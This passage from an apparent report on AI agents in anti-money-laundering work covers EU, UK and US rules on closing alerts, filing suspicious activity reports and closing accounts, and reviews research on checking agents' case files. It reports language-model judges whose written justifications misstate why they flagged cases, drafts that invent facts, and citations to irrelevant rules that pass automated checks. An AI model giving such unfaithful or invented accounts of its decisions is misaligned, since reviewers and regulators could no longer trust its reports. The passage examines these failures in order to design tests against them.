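Under the limit on data, an agent could use the importer's account history, because due diligence includes monitoring transactions. But earlier SARs fall outside the regulation's due diligence chapter, as does information from other banks in an information-sharing partnership. Article 69 nevertheless requires a bank to assess activity against any relevant information it has. Read literally, these provisions might force an agent that decides alone to ignore an earlier SAR that the bank must take into account. The cautious solution is to pass such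 cases to a person.

The UK became more permissive with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22. A company may now generally make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if it informs the person affected and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as religion or political opinions. A bank cannot make a significant decision without such involvement if it processes the data under the Act's new ground of "recognised legitimate interests", which includes preventing crime.

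The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22. Its bank regulators focus on whether a compliance programme is "reasonably designed" to meet the bank's reporting duties.

### Closing an alert

Closing an alert usually leaves the customer's account as it was, so GDPR Article 22 is unlikely to apply. Article 76 of the AMLR does not list alert closure among the decisions that need human intervention. Draft guidelines of 3 June 2026 from the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) would let banks close alerts automatically only if automated analysis finds no sign of suspicious or unusual activity and no other material risk indicator, according to the law firm CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*. The consultation ended on 3 September, and CMS expected the final guidelines in the last quarter of 2026.

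Under that wording, an agent could probably close an alert that a data error had caused. It could not close the importer's alert on the evidence so far. If the agent then found proof that the owner trades at weekend markets, its authority to close the alert would depend on whether a good explanation stops 11 deposits just under $10,000 from being "unusual". The Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026) points out that the draft repeatedly uses "materially" without defining it, which could lead countries to interpret it differently. The association represents payment companies, including PayPal and Revolut, which would have to follow the guidelines.

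From July 2027, EU banks must also keep a record of each assessment of possibly suspicious activity, including the information they considered and the result. Article 77 of the EU regulation applies this duty "whether or not such assessment results in a suspicious transaction report". Banks must normally keep the record for five years after the customer relationship ends. FinCEN requires no such record in the United States, but an agent can write one easily. A bank that discards these records will struggle to find alerts the agent closed wrongly.

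American regulators have said more about activity that never triggers an alert. Christina Cornell-Pape, acting chief of AML at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, said that banks "don't have to manually look through the information if it doesn't pop up" on their automated systems, according to ABA Banking Journal. Her statement does not address what an agent may do with an alert once it appears.

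Under Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, individual bank employees can commit an offence by failing to report when they suspect laundering or have reasonable grounds to suspect it. If an agent closes an alert that nobody reads, it is unclear which employee, if any, had those grounds. The Money Laundering Regulations 2017 still require the bank to have adequate controls.

### Filing a report, or deciding not to

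Under the EU regulation, a bank's compliance officer will be responsible for reporting suspicions and must send each SAR to the national financial intelligence unit (FIU). It does not expressly require the officer to investigate every case personally, and Article 76 does not list reporting among the decisions that need human intervention. The regulation therefore seems to allow an agent to select cases and draft reports, as long as the officer remains answerable for them. A bank may not outsource the reporting itself to a software supplier, because Article 18 allows such outsourcing only to another firm that the regulation covers, in the same corporate group and country.

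A decision to report can also stop a payment. Under Article 71, a bank that suspects a transaction must file a SAR and follow any instructions from the FIU before carrying it out. If no contrary instruction arrives within three working days, the bank may make the payment after assessing the risks. In the importer's case, an agent that decided to report would delay the next wire to the trading company. Article 76 mentions only occasional transactions, so it is unclear whether holding an existing customer's payment requires human intervention too.

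In the UK, more of the responsibility falls on an individual. Each bank has a nominated officer, who must consider internal reports alongside other relevant information and decide whether they give grounds for suspicion. If they do, the officer must report to the National Crime Agency as soon as practicable or face up to five years in prison. An agent can prepare the file, but the officer keeps the duty and the criminal liability.

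American law places the duty to file suspicious activity reports (SARs) on the bank. KPMG's interviewee ruled out leaving a SAR decision to a computer, but the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has accepted an exception. In *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019), the OCC agreed that a bank could file SARs on possible structuring directly from alerts, without anyone investigating first. Software would complete the form and write the narrative, generally within 30 days of the alert. FinCEN's October 2025 answers leave this letter in place.

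The OCC's permission came with tight conditions:

- The system covered only American consumer accounts and alerts that related solely to structuring.
- A person would investigate if the customer had an earlier SAR, if a different type of alert had fired, or if the account had sent or received wires involving certain high-risk countries at around the same time.
- Any new alert within 90 days would lead to a manual review, as would a police request for the underlying data.
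- Staff would check a sample of the filed reports and amend any that were deficient.

The importer would not qualify because the account belongs to a business. The wires abroad might have ruled it out as well.

The OCC reasoned that reporting structuring is easier to automate than reporting other suspicious activity, because the amounts and timing of deposits can themselves give a bank an objective reason to suspect it. A transaction that merely looks out of character calls for more investigation, because the bank must file a report if it knows of no reasonable explanation "after examining the available facts". Under FinCEN's 2025 answer on deposits near $10,000, however, a bank that files on the pattern alone may send reports that the law does not require.

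The letter concerns filing and does not similarly permit an agent to decide against filing. The OCC also took no position on whether automatic reports carry the usual protection from civil liability, and refused to suspend penalties while the bank tried out the system. National banks may apply in writing for exemptions from SAR requirements under a rule the OCC finalised in 2022, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC Finalizes Rule Allowing Exemptions from SAR Requirements* (2022).

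### Changing a risk rating

Under Article 76, a person must intervene if an agent's new rating for a customer would increase or reduce the bank's checks on the account. Reductions need particular attention because customers have no reason to complain about them, and a mistake could hide crime for years.

Article 18 also forbids banks from outsourcing the decision on a customer's risk profile. A bank that runs a supplier's software on its own systems, with its own criteria, probably still makes the decision itself. That is harder to argue if the supplier hosts the agent, updates it and chooses how the agent weighs the evidence. AMLA's guidelines on outsourcing are due by 10 July 2027, the day the regulation starts to apply, so banks may have to sign contracts before they know how the guidelines treat such arrangements.

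A bank remains fully liable for any task it outsources and must be able to show supervisors that it understands the supplier's approach. AMLA's draft monitoring guidelines would require banks to obtain "sufficient information" from suppliers, but would not require a full technical account of how a model works. The Electronic Money Association wants AMLA to confirm that "sufficient information" excludes source code, model parameters and training data. Its proposed test is whether the bank can explain and challenge the tool's outputs, assumptions and limitations. That test would work for many tools, but a bank may struggle to challenge an assumption that the supplier has not revealed.

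Banks can also share ratings with each other. Article 75 allows members of an information-sharing partnership to exchange AI-generated information only if the process that produced it had adequate human oversight. The receiving bank must assess the information for itself before using it to make decisions about a customer.

British and American law are less specific on ratings. In the UK, whether a rating is significant would depend largely on its consequences for the individual. One that led to a few extra document requests might not be significant, but one that automatically blocked someone's payments probably would be.

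### Refusing or ending an account

An EU bank will need meaningful human intervention to turn away a new customer or drop an existing one on an agent's recommendation, even when the law leaves the bank little choice. Article 21 requires a bank to end the relationship if it cannot complete the required customer checks, and to consider filing a SAR. An agent can find that a document is missing, but a person still has to check that the customer did not send it to a different department.

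AMLA's draft would let banks temporarily suspend transactions, without closing the account, while they wait for updated information. The Electronic Money Association objects that the draft sets no maximum period, so customers could face long restrictions. A suspension of several months could ruin a small importer just as a closure could, but Article 76 does not mention suspensions.

In the UK, payment providers must generally give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation when they end a contract made on or after 28 April 2026, with exceptions for financial crime. US federal anti-money-laundering law gives customers no general right to an explanation or an appeal.

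### Explaining a closure without tipping off

Suppose the importer banks in Ireland in 2028. The agent recommends closing the account, and an employee reviews the file and agrees. The owner then asks why.

If the bank closed the account because she ignored two requests for her supplier's invoices, it can tell her so. She can then send the invoices or show that she already sent them.

The difficulty arises if the bank has filed a SAR and is closing the account because of the same suspicion. Article 73 of the European Union's regulation forbids the bank to disclose the report, or to reveal that it has assessed her transactions for suspicion or that a laundering analysis "is being, or may be, carried out". Article 76 exempts SARs from the right to an explanation, but the scope of the exemption is uncertain. On a narrow reading, it covers only the decision to file, and the bank must still explain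 the closure. A broader reading would also cover a closure that follows from the report, which would leave many of the customers with most at stake without an explanation.

In its 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU held that a customer had a right to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit rating, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be, according to the judgment on BAILII, a legal database.

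In such an explanation, the bank might tell the importer that it would have kept the account if monthly cash deposits had stayed below $15,000 and the foreign payee had been an established company. That would help an honest owner respond, but it would also show a launderer how to avoid the next alert and strongly suggest that the bank had examined the deposits for laundering. The ruling concerned decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not apply to a closure that an employee has properly reviewed. Courts could still use it as a guide to what "explanation" means in Article 76.

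If the bank acted on suspicion, a letter that cites "commercial reasons" misstates how it reached the decision. A more defensible letter would give the closing date, state that automated analysis contributed and that an employee reviewed the decision, list the general types of account information used, and explain how to submit documents and challenge the outcome. The bank would need to use similar wording for closures that involve no SAR, so that customers could not infer from omissions that a report had been filed. It is unsettled whether such a general letter satisfies Article 76.

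The same problem arises if the owner challenges the closure, because whoever hears the challenge needs the full file. The CJEU dealt with a similar problem for trade secrets and other people's data in the Dun & Bradstreet case. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the company must give the disputed material to the authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. This approach might work for SARs, but the ruling did not cover tipping off. Article 73 allows disclosure to competent authorities, but it is less clear whether a data protection authority or a civil court hearing the owner's claim would qualify.

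British banks face this conflict when a customer requests a copy of their personal data after the bank has reported a suspicion. The Joint Money Laundering Steering Group, which writes the industry's guidance, has revised its advice on these requests and sent it to the Treasury for approval, according to A&O Shearman's *UK JMLSG Final Amendments To Part 1 of AML/CFT Guidance*. The conflict is smaller in the United States, mainly because customers there have fewer rights to an explanation.

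### Wrongful closures and appeals

Closed accounts are much easier to count than wrongly closed ones. In its surveys, GAO counted the banks that had dropped customers over laundering risk, but that count does not show how many of those customers were innocent or whether an agent would have treated them better or worse than staff did.

Customer complaints are a weak guide to the agent's error rate. The importer's owner could answer the bank's suspicion with her market receipts and the insurance policy that limits cash on the premises, but only if she knew that the cash was the problem. Guilty customers may prefer not to complain. If few customers win an appeal, the agent may be accurate, or the customers may not know what to argue.

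Court action is also slow. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained to a German data protection authority in October 2018. The CJEU ruled in December 2023, and her case then had to return to the German court. Few businesses could survive that long without a bank account. UK consumers and small businesses have a quicker route through the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can review a closure without showing the customer all of the bank's evidence.

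Investigators who have not seen the agent's recommendations can give the bank better evidence by re-examining a random sample of all closures, including those nobody challenged. If they find 8 of 200 unjustified, the estimated error rate is 4%, however many customers complained.

### How the EU AI Act classifies these systems

The AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* sets out the areas covered by the Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III, which include employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. AML monitoring by banks is not on the list. The entry on creditworthiness expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and the law enforcement entries concern systems used by authorities or on their behalf. *Europe's regulatory roadmap 2026*, from the Payments Association,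 an industry body, describes AI transaction monitoring as high-risk, but the Act's text does not support this as a general rule.

An agent that only investigates a bank's alerts is therefore probably not high-risk. It probably would be high-risk if the bank also used the agent's output to assess people's creditworthiness. The European Commission's draft guidelines may help classify agents with such mixed uses.

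The Payments Association also cites an outdated August deadline. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A system outside the high-risk category must still comply with the GDPR, because *Recital 10* of the AI Act confirms that people keep their rights over solely automated decisions.

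### Whether approval in seconds is enough

None of these laws sets a minimum time for human review. Under Article 76, the review is meant to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate, so the time needed depends on what the reviewer has to check. Someone who approves 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. That might be enough to confirm that a company never supplied its owners' names, but not to check a year of the importer's transactions, the wire records and the trading company's registration. In that case, the reviewer would in effect be approving the agent's summary.

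The EU's data protection authorities said in guidelines they revised in 2018 that human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. By that standard, a bank weakens its review if employees can approve a closure with one click but need a manager's permission to reject it.

After the SCHUFA ruling, a bank may find it hard to argue that its staff make the decisions if they approve nearly every recommendation from an agent. A high approval rate does not prove that staff simply defer to the agent, though, since careful reviewers would also agree with a very accurate agent most of the time. The bank's argument would be stronger if it could show which records reviewers opened, how long they spent on difficult cases and why they rejected any recommendations.

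The law is poorly suited to systems that assist human decision-makers without fully replacing them. Palmiotto (2024), in *When is a decision automated?*, uses evidence from migration and asylum cases to argue that legal definitions fail to capture such systems. AMLA's draft, as quoted by the compliance technology company Zyphe, asks for "effective human oversight, where needed", but that phrase does not specify when a bank needs it. In the UK, a company judging whether human involvement in a decision was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

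EU courts are unlikely to interpret Article 76 for some time, because it does not apply until July 2027. Until they do, a bank could ask its reviewers to write down the main reason for each account closure, with the record that supports it, before they see the agent's recommendation. This would take far longer than 72 seconds in a case like the importer's, but account closures are much rarer than alerts.

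## Making the agent's case file and report checkable

A reviewer can only test an agent's recommendation against what the case file contains, whether the review takes 72 seconds or an hour. The file therefore needs to show the source of each statement (its provenance), what counts against the recommendation, and what the agent could not find out. Even a well-sourced file can mislead, because the reasons an agent writes down may not be the ones that produced its decision.

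### What each reader needs

To decide a case, an investigator needs the few facts that matter most, a link to each underlying record, the best innocent explanation and a list of open questions. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, published *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites a theory that people can follow only about seven rules at a time, so a file with 40 warning signs explains very little.

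An auditor checking months later whether the bank followed its own procedures needs the records as they stood at the time, the version of the agent and its instructions, every search (including those that found nothing), and any changes the investigator made.

Supervisors care more about the pattern across thousands of cases. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which identify the inputs behind one output, from global ones, which describe how a model behaves overall. A clear explanation of the importer's case is local, so it does not show that the agent treats similar importers alike.

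Police officers who read a SAR need to know the people, accounts, dates and amounts involved, and have little use for the agent's reasoning. They usually see only the report, but they can ask for the supporting records, which the bank must keep for five years after filing, according to FFIEC.

### Scores, citations and the model's own account

A feature score measures how much one input raised or lowered a statistical model's output. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* describes a system at the Singapore bank OCBC that calculates these scores with a method called SHAP. For each customer, SHAP divides the difference between the model's output and a baseline among 280 inputs, such as the customer's age or the ratio of money coming in to money going out, so the baseline and the scores add up exactly to the output. A language model receives the ten largest scores and turns them into a short text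 for the analyst.

Feature scores show which inputs affected the model's output, but not whether the customer had a good reason for the behaviour. OCBC's output format has fields for red flags, reasons and references to evidence, but none for innocent explanations. In one published example, the language model wrote that "the entity has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)" and suggested that someone might be misusing established accounts. The customer's age is the underlying model's most influential input, so the 32 years may be how old the customer was.

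Independent evaluators rated the texts for 20 alerts on a scale from 1 to 5. Texts from the language model that OCBC chose averaged 4.20 for factual accuracy and 2.90 for completeness. The three models tested sometimes overstated a feature score tenfold. All 20 alerts were confirmed money-mule cases, so the ratings do not show how the models would describe an innocent customer.

Cited evidence is easier to check because a reviewer can open the record and confirm that the importer deposited a certain sum on a certain day. The citation does not prove that the deposit influenced the agent's recommendation or that the conclusion follows from it.

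A language model can also write out its reasoning. It produces this account by predicting likely words, as it does with any other text, so the account is not guaranteed to match the calculation behind the decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that such accounts can resemble human reasoning without reflecting how the model reached its conclusion. An explanation is called faithful if it reflects what produced the decision.

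Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, tested how much the two can differ in a system that monitors Bitcoin transactions. One agent gathers evidence, another finds relevant regulations, and a language model acting as a judge gives a verdict with a written justification. A checking step can cancel the verdict if the cited regulations do not support it. Separately, a fixed rule flags any case where a linked Bitcoin wallet has a risk score of at least 0.90.

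The researchers ran 120 cases with every combination of the judge, the checking step and the fixed rule switched on or off, and measured how each component changed the chance of a flag. The fixed rule accounted for about 94% of that chance. The judge itself flagged only legitimate transactions, and the checking step cancelled most of those flags. An auditor who read the judge's justifications would have learned almost nothing about why the system flagged a case.

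In another test, the researchers gave the judge the same evidence twice and changed only the risk score, from 0.10 to 0.90. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model in the original system, changed its verdict nearly every time, partly because its instructions were to match the verdict to the score. But when cases included plain facts that contradicted the score, it still followed the wrong score 96% of the time. A larger model from the same family did so 16% of the time.

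Hiding the score from the judge did not solve the problem, because the agent that gathered the evidence had already seen it. The numbers of wallet searches and failed searches in the file were enough to predict fairly well whether the hidden score was high or low.

These were older and fairly small models, and only 8 of the 120 cases involved transactions labelled illicit, so the percentages are weak evidence about a current agent at a bank. A bank can easily run the same test by changing the monitoring score and nothing else. If the agent's recommendation on the importer changes, its paragraph about deposits and wires leaves out at least part of the real reason.

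### Tying the recommendation to evidence

Torres and colleagues designed their triage system so that software can check much of each explanation. The system first filters the bank's records by customer, date, type of alert and access rights, then ranks the remaining items by relevance. It takes a set number of items from each category (policies, customer data, transactions and similar past cases) so that no category crowds out the others. It also removes near-duplicates, prioritizes the latest version of each policy and gives every item a fixed identifier. Because the access filter runs before the language model receives any records, a restricted SAR cannot leak into a file whose readers aren't allowed to see it.

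The language model then fills in the same format used for the importer, which lists supporting, contrary and missing evidence separately. Every paragraph of its rationale must cite at least one item of evidence. An automatic verifier checks that the cited items exist and that amounts, dates and the order of events match the records. For instance, if the model has added up the deposits wrongly, the verifier flags the error and the model tries again.

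A rationale can pass all these checks and still cite evidence that made no difference to the decision. The last step therefore changes the case and checks how the recommendation and rationale respond. In a decision counterfactual, the system looks for a small, realistic edit δ to an alert *a* that reverses the recommendation f, so that f(a ⊕ δ) ≠ f(a). The edit might remove one suspicious payment or lower a payee's risk rating. In an evidence counterfactual, the system removes an item the rationale relied on. The new rationale should stop citing that item, and the recommendation should move in the expected direction.

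Torres and colleagues tested the system on simulated payment networks and on an artificial data set of 20,000 alerts and over 16 million transactions, modelled on records from Spar Nord. They trained on the earliest 70% of alerts and tested on the latest 20%. In the results below, precision is the share of escalated alerts that were truly suspicious, and recall is the share of suspicious alerts that the system escalated.

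| Method | Precision | Recall | Sentences whose cited source contains the same facts | Explanation adjusts when key evidence is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 18% | 78% | n/a | n/a |
| Statistical model of account features | 42% | 66% | n/a | n/a |
| Statistical model of payment networks | 46% | 71% | n/a | n/a |
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% | 54% | 39% |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 49% | 73% | 83% | 57% |
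| The same, with counterfactual checks | 53% | 75% | 88% | 76% |

The language model alone did worse than either statistical model, and only 62% of its citations pointed to items that existed. Retrieval raised that share to 96%. The counterfactual checks had their largest effect on whether explanations adjusted properly (last column), although about a quarter still failed to. The full system missed 25% of suspicious alerts, slightly more than the fixed rules did.

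Some of these measures are weaker than they sound. A sentence counted as supported if its source contained the same names and numbers, even if its conclusion didn't follow from that source. The system found a valid reversing edit for 58% of alerts, but a separate rules engine or scoring model determined whether the edit mattered, so this figure partly reflects how that engine or model behaves.

No compliance expert reviewed the explanations. The data sets labelled alerts only as suspicious or normal, so the researchers had to define the "monitor" category themselves. The paper does not name its language models and refers to a missing section on the counterfactual procedure, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. A bank can copy the design but will need its own measurements on real cases.

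### A case file for the importer

The table below gives the source, contrary evidence and gap for each claim about the importer. The codes are record identifiers that a reviewer could click on.

| Claim | Source record | Contrary evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cash rose far above normal | T1–T11: $102,300 in three weeks. H1: about $12,000 a month before. K1: bank expects up to $15,000 | None found | Where the cash came from |
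| 2. The owner may be avoiding the $10,000 report | T1–T11: 11 deposits of $8,600 to $9,900, at three branches | R1: a deposit of $12,400 eight months ago, which the bank reported | Why she chose these amounts and branches |
| 3. The money goes to a company the bank does not know | W1–W3: wires of $98,000. C1: company registered five months ago | None found | What the wires paid for |

**Recommendation:** escalate, with moderate confidence. Ask for sales records and the supplier's invoices.

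The agent's news search on the trading company found nothing. The file should record the search terms and sources, but it should not list the result as evidence for either side, because a five-month-old company would often have no news coverage whether or not it was honest.

Claim 2 is worded "may be avoiding" because the deposits do not establish the owner's purpose. An agent that wrote "the owner is structuring deposits" would present its conclusion as if it were a fact from the records. AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency and anti-money-laundering regulator, similarly tells businesses that a single one of its warning signs may not suggest suspicious activity.

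Suppose the file is the same except that it now includes an insurance policy, dated before the first deposit, that covers no more than $10,000 of cash on the premises. The first row below shows how the agent should respond, and the other rows give further tests.

| Change to the file | Recommendation | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Add the insurance policy | Still escalate, with less confidence | The policy explains the amounts, so claim 2 weakens. Claims 1 and 3 now carry the case |
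| Add the policy, market sales records that match the deposits, and invoices that match the wires | Dismiss or monitor | Every claim has a documented explanation |
| Remove R1, the reported deposit of $12,400 | Escalate, with more confidence | Nothing now counts against claim 2, and the rationale no longer mentions the deposit |
| List the deposits in a different order | No change | No change |

The insurance policy should change the agent's reasons but not its recommendation. A test that counted only reversed recommendations would mark this correct response as a failure. It would be worrying if the rationale still opened with the $10,000 limit as if the policy did not exist.

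The bank should first run the unchanged file several times, because some language models give different answers to the same question. Chaughule and colleagues found this in a test of RiskTagger, a published tool that grades how suspicious cryptocurrency addresses are. Rerunning it on identical inputs changed the grade for 21 of 40 addresses. Adding high-risk tags to the inputs also changed 21 of 40, so the test showed no effect of the tags beyond the ordinary variation between runs. The researchers used a smaller language model than RiskTagger's own, which may have made the grades less stable.

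### What supervisors might accept

Some guidelines expect a bank to explain how a model arrived at an outcome. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues doubt that a strict reading of this requirement suits language models with billions of parameters. SHAP and similar explanation methods can misrepresent the model's actual decision, and a small change in the data can produce a very different explanation. There is also no generally accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct.

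A paper that gives its writers' own views, not those of the BIS, proposes that the standard for explaining a model's decisions should rise with the risk. The standard would be highest for decisions that a bank must explain to outsiders and those where an error could do serious harm. Banks might have to use several explanation methods together and justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one.

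They would also let supervisors make limited exceptions for a model that falls somewhat short of explainability requirements but performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as frequent retesting, closer monitoring, human oversight and an automatic way to halt the model.

Under that approach, an agent that only collects the importer's records would need little more than good provenance, but one that closes alerts would have to meet a demanding standard. The bank could not claim an exception for it without evidence that it outperforms simpler methods, and in the experiment by Torres and colleagues, the language model alone performed worse than ordinary statistical methods.

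A bank could avoid much of the difficulty by having a rule or a simple statistical model make the recommendation and using the language model to collect and describe the evidence. The bank should then state this in the case file, for example: "Rule 14 escalated this alert. The text below summarises the records and did not affect the decision."

Many banks buy their agents from suppliers, who may not reveal how a model works. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by British regulators in which half of the firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because third parties had supplied it. A bank can still run counterfactual tests, such as adding an insurance policy to a test file and running the agent again, without seeing the supplier's code.

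### What the SAR narrative must contain

If the investigator and the bank's decision-maker agree that the importer's case is suspicious, someone has to turn the case file into a SAR. FFIEC asks the bank to explain in the narrative who, what, when, where and why, and how the activity worked. The narrative should give individual dates and amounts where possible, not just totals. Any description of the flow of funds should include both the source and the destination of the money. To explain why the activity looks suspicious, the bank should contrast it with what similar customers normally do.

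In an example very close to the importer's case, the FFIEC says that a bank that matches apparent structuring with outgoing transfers should describe both in the narrative, including the dates, destinations, amounts, accounts and beneficiaries. A report on the importer that covered only the 11 deposits would leave out the trading company, which may be the police's best lead.

The bank can attach one spreadsheet of transactions, up to one megabyte. It should describe any other supporting documents in the narrative and keep them on file. An agent therefore cannot meet the standard by attaching its whole case file and writing two sentences. It has to select what to include, and errors in that selection are hard to see.

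### Dividing the drafting among agents

Naik and colleagues began by giving raw case data to general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The drafts were coherent for simple cases. In complex cases, the models invented interactions and transactions even when told to add nothing, and the time investigators spent on corrections cancelled out the time saved.

Co-Investigator AI splits the work among several components. Software first converts the alert data into structured summaries. A privacy component masks names and other sensitive details before any text goes to an outside language model. One agent then estimates which types of crime fit the case, and a planning agent calls specialist agents to examine, for example, payment speed, risky countries or unusual locations. Another agent searches news and sanctions lists. The drafting agent combines the results, and the privacy component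 restores the real names so that an investigator can check the draft against the records.

A separate agent then checks the draft's amounts, dates, places and identities against the structured data and the specialists' findings. It flags any mismatch for the investigator, who edits the text. This catches errors made during drafting but would probably miss earlier ones. For example, if the first step dropped a wire transfer, the transfer would be missing from both the draft and the data used to check it. Naik and colleagues also give no figures for how often the masking misses a name, which matters because SARs are confidential.

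Six investigators from one global financial technology company rated the drafts from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.52 for the completeness of the narrative and 3.06 for efficiency gains. The paper does not report how many drafts or cases they read.

Naik and colleagues present the second figure as a time saving of about 61%, but nobody timed the work. They divided 3.06 by the maximum score of 5, a method that would turn even the lowest possible rating into a 20% saving. They also describe an average rating of 5 for detecting unusual locations as "perfect accuracy". The ratings show only that six experienced people found the drafts moderately useful.

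### Faults in a draft, and how to expose them

The agent's draft may contain an invented fact, such as that the importer made 12 deposits when the records show fewer, or that she "became evasive when questioned" when no one questioned her. Software can compare every amount, date and name with the records, which would catch the wrong number of deposits. It would miss the claim about evasiveness, which contains nothing of that kind to compare. The bank can also reject any sentence that lacks a citation. In tests by Torres and colleagues, numerical errors fell from 11% to 3% with checks of this kind.

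The draft describes the deposits and wires accurately but omits an innocent explanation, the insurance policy. A citation check cannot find this omission, because everything in the text is true. OCBC's evaluators might also have missed it, because their completeness score measured how well the text covered signs of risk.

A bank can check whether the agent reports innocent explanations by putting a known one into a set of test files and counting how many drafts mention it. On live cases, a second person can read the records before reading the draft, list the best innocent explanations, and then see which ones the draft includes. If one is missing, the bank should find out whether the agent retrieved the relevant record but didn't use it, or never retrieved it. Retrieval can miss most of the relevant material. In tests by Chaughule and colleagues, the system's searches found only 14% of the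 regulations relevant to a case, while searches built from the facts of the case found 52%.

A citation can be accurate and still not support the claim. Suppose the draft cites the rule on reporting cash above $10,000 as the reason for suspecting the importer, who deposited $8,600 to $9,900 on each of 11 separate days. The draft quotes the rule accurately, but the rule does not apply to deposits of that size.

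Chaughule and colleagues produced this fault on purpose by swapping the relevant regulations in test cases for ones about a different kind of laundering. The judge often flagged the case anyway and quoted an irrelevant regulation as its basis. One model quoted an irrelevant regulation in 87 of 98 flags, and a larger one in 103 of 138. Every quotation passed the system's citation check, which only looked for matching text. A bank can run the same test. It can also show a reviewer one claim beside its cited passage, with the rest of the draft hidden, and ask whether the claim follows from the passage.

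Uniform wording can hide the facts that matter. The sentence "The customer conducted cash deposits inconsistent with the expected profile, followed by international transfers to an unfamiliar counterparty" is accurate, but it would fit thousands of other customers. A more useful version would say that after a year of depositing about $12,000 a month, the owner deposited $102,300 in three weeks and sent nearly all of it to a company registered five months earlier.

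Co-Investigator AI might encourage the vaguer style, because it stores past narratives and checks new ones for consistency with them. To test for this, a bank can remove the names and numbers from a batch of drafts and see how many become nearly identical. It can also ask an investigator to match five anonymised narratives to their case files. If the investigator cannot do this, the police will not learn much from the reports.

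### More reports, or better ones?

In late 2025, officials from AUSTRAC, Australia's financial regulator, met several banks to urge more careful use of AI and privately reprimanded one major bank, according to industry sources cited in The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it with AI-generated suspicious activity*. Katie Miller, AUSTRAC's deputy chief executive, said the agency did not want a flood of "low-quality" computer-generated reports.

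Banks have little reason to limit how many reports they file. "You're not going to get in trouble from filing too much," a specialist named Richards told Thomson Reuters. Cheaper drafting alone may not increase filing much, because writing and filing are a small part of the expense in GAO's figures and were probably never the main restraint. An agent that takes a case from alert to finished report is different, because it also removes most of the cost of investigating. Closing a case properly without filing requires a good explanation for the activity, so if a polished report is ready in minutes, filing becomes the quickest way to clear the queue.

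Nie, Liu and Wang (2025) write in *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* that AI can produce higher-quality reports and speed up their submission, but they measure neither. The claim about quality is most plausible for basic completeness. Software can easily detect a missing date or beneficiary, though it cannot make a weak suspicion worth reporting. FinCEN was asking banks for fuller narratives long before language models, and for completed form fields on where the activity occurred and what type it was. FFIEC still complains of narratives that are incomplete, incorrect or disorganised.

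Filing too few reports can also be a problem. AUSTRAC found that 98% of Australian wealth management businesses filed no suspicious matter reports, the local equivalent of SARs, in 2025. Three businesses filed nearly two-thirds of the sector's total. A tool that makes the first report easier to write could help firms that have never written one.

The best test would be whether agent-drafted reports help the police more often than reports written by people, but few banks could measure this alone. The Bank Policy Institute found that a median of 4% of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry. To reliably detect a rise from 4% to 5%, a bank would need nearly 7,000 reports of each kind. The authorities receive enough reports to make the comparison, but they would need to know which ones an agent had drafted.

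A bank can also monitor its filing rate. If 4% of alerts led to a SAR before the bank introduced the agent and 8% do now, with the same customers and alert thresholds, the agent has either found crime that investigators used to miss or made weak cases look strong. To find out which, the bank can give experienced investigators a sample of the case files without the drafted narratives and ask which cases they would have reported.

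## Testing an agent before it closes alerts

A well-sourced case file lets a reviewer judge one recommendation, but before a bank lets an agent close alerts without human review, it needs to know how often the agent would be wrong across thousands of them. This is hard to measure because banks rarely have a reliable record of which alerts should have been closed.

### Why the right answers are hard to obtain

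Tests usually compare an agent's decisions with the bank's own past decisions, which record only what analysts believed at the time. Östman, Callisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *AMLgentex* that suspicious activity reports often contain "unverified or subjective suspicions". Suppose 100 alerts deserved to be reported and analysts reported only 90. An agent that escalated all 100 would lose marks for the ten that analysts missed, while an agent that repeated their mistakes would get a perfect score.

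Criminal convictions would make better labels, but they are too rare to test a system on, as *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026) found in a study of a Norwegian insurer. Banks also seldom learn what happens to the reports they file. GAO found in 2022 that American law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful the reports are, so FinCEN cannot tell the banks. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) recommended that the Justice Department develop a way to compile investigation outcomes across the government. The department gave the work to a drug enforcement task force, then shut the task force down in 2025. The recommendation remains open.

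FinCEN does publish aggregate figures. Its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that financial institutions filed 4.8 million SARs that year, and that 11.7% of the investigations opened by the tax authority's criminal division began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing. A bank cannot tell from these figures which of its own reports were useful.

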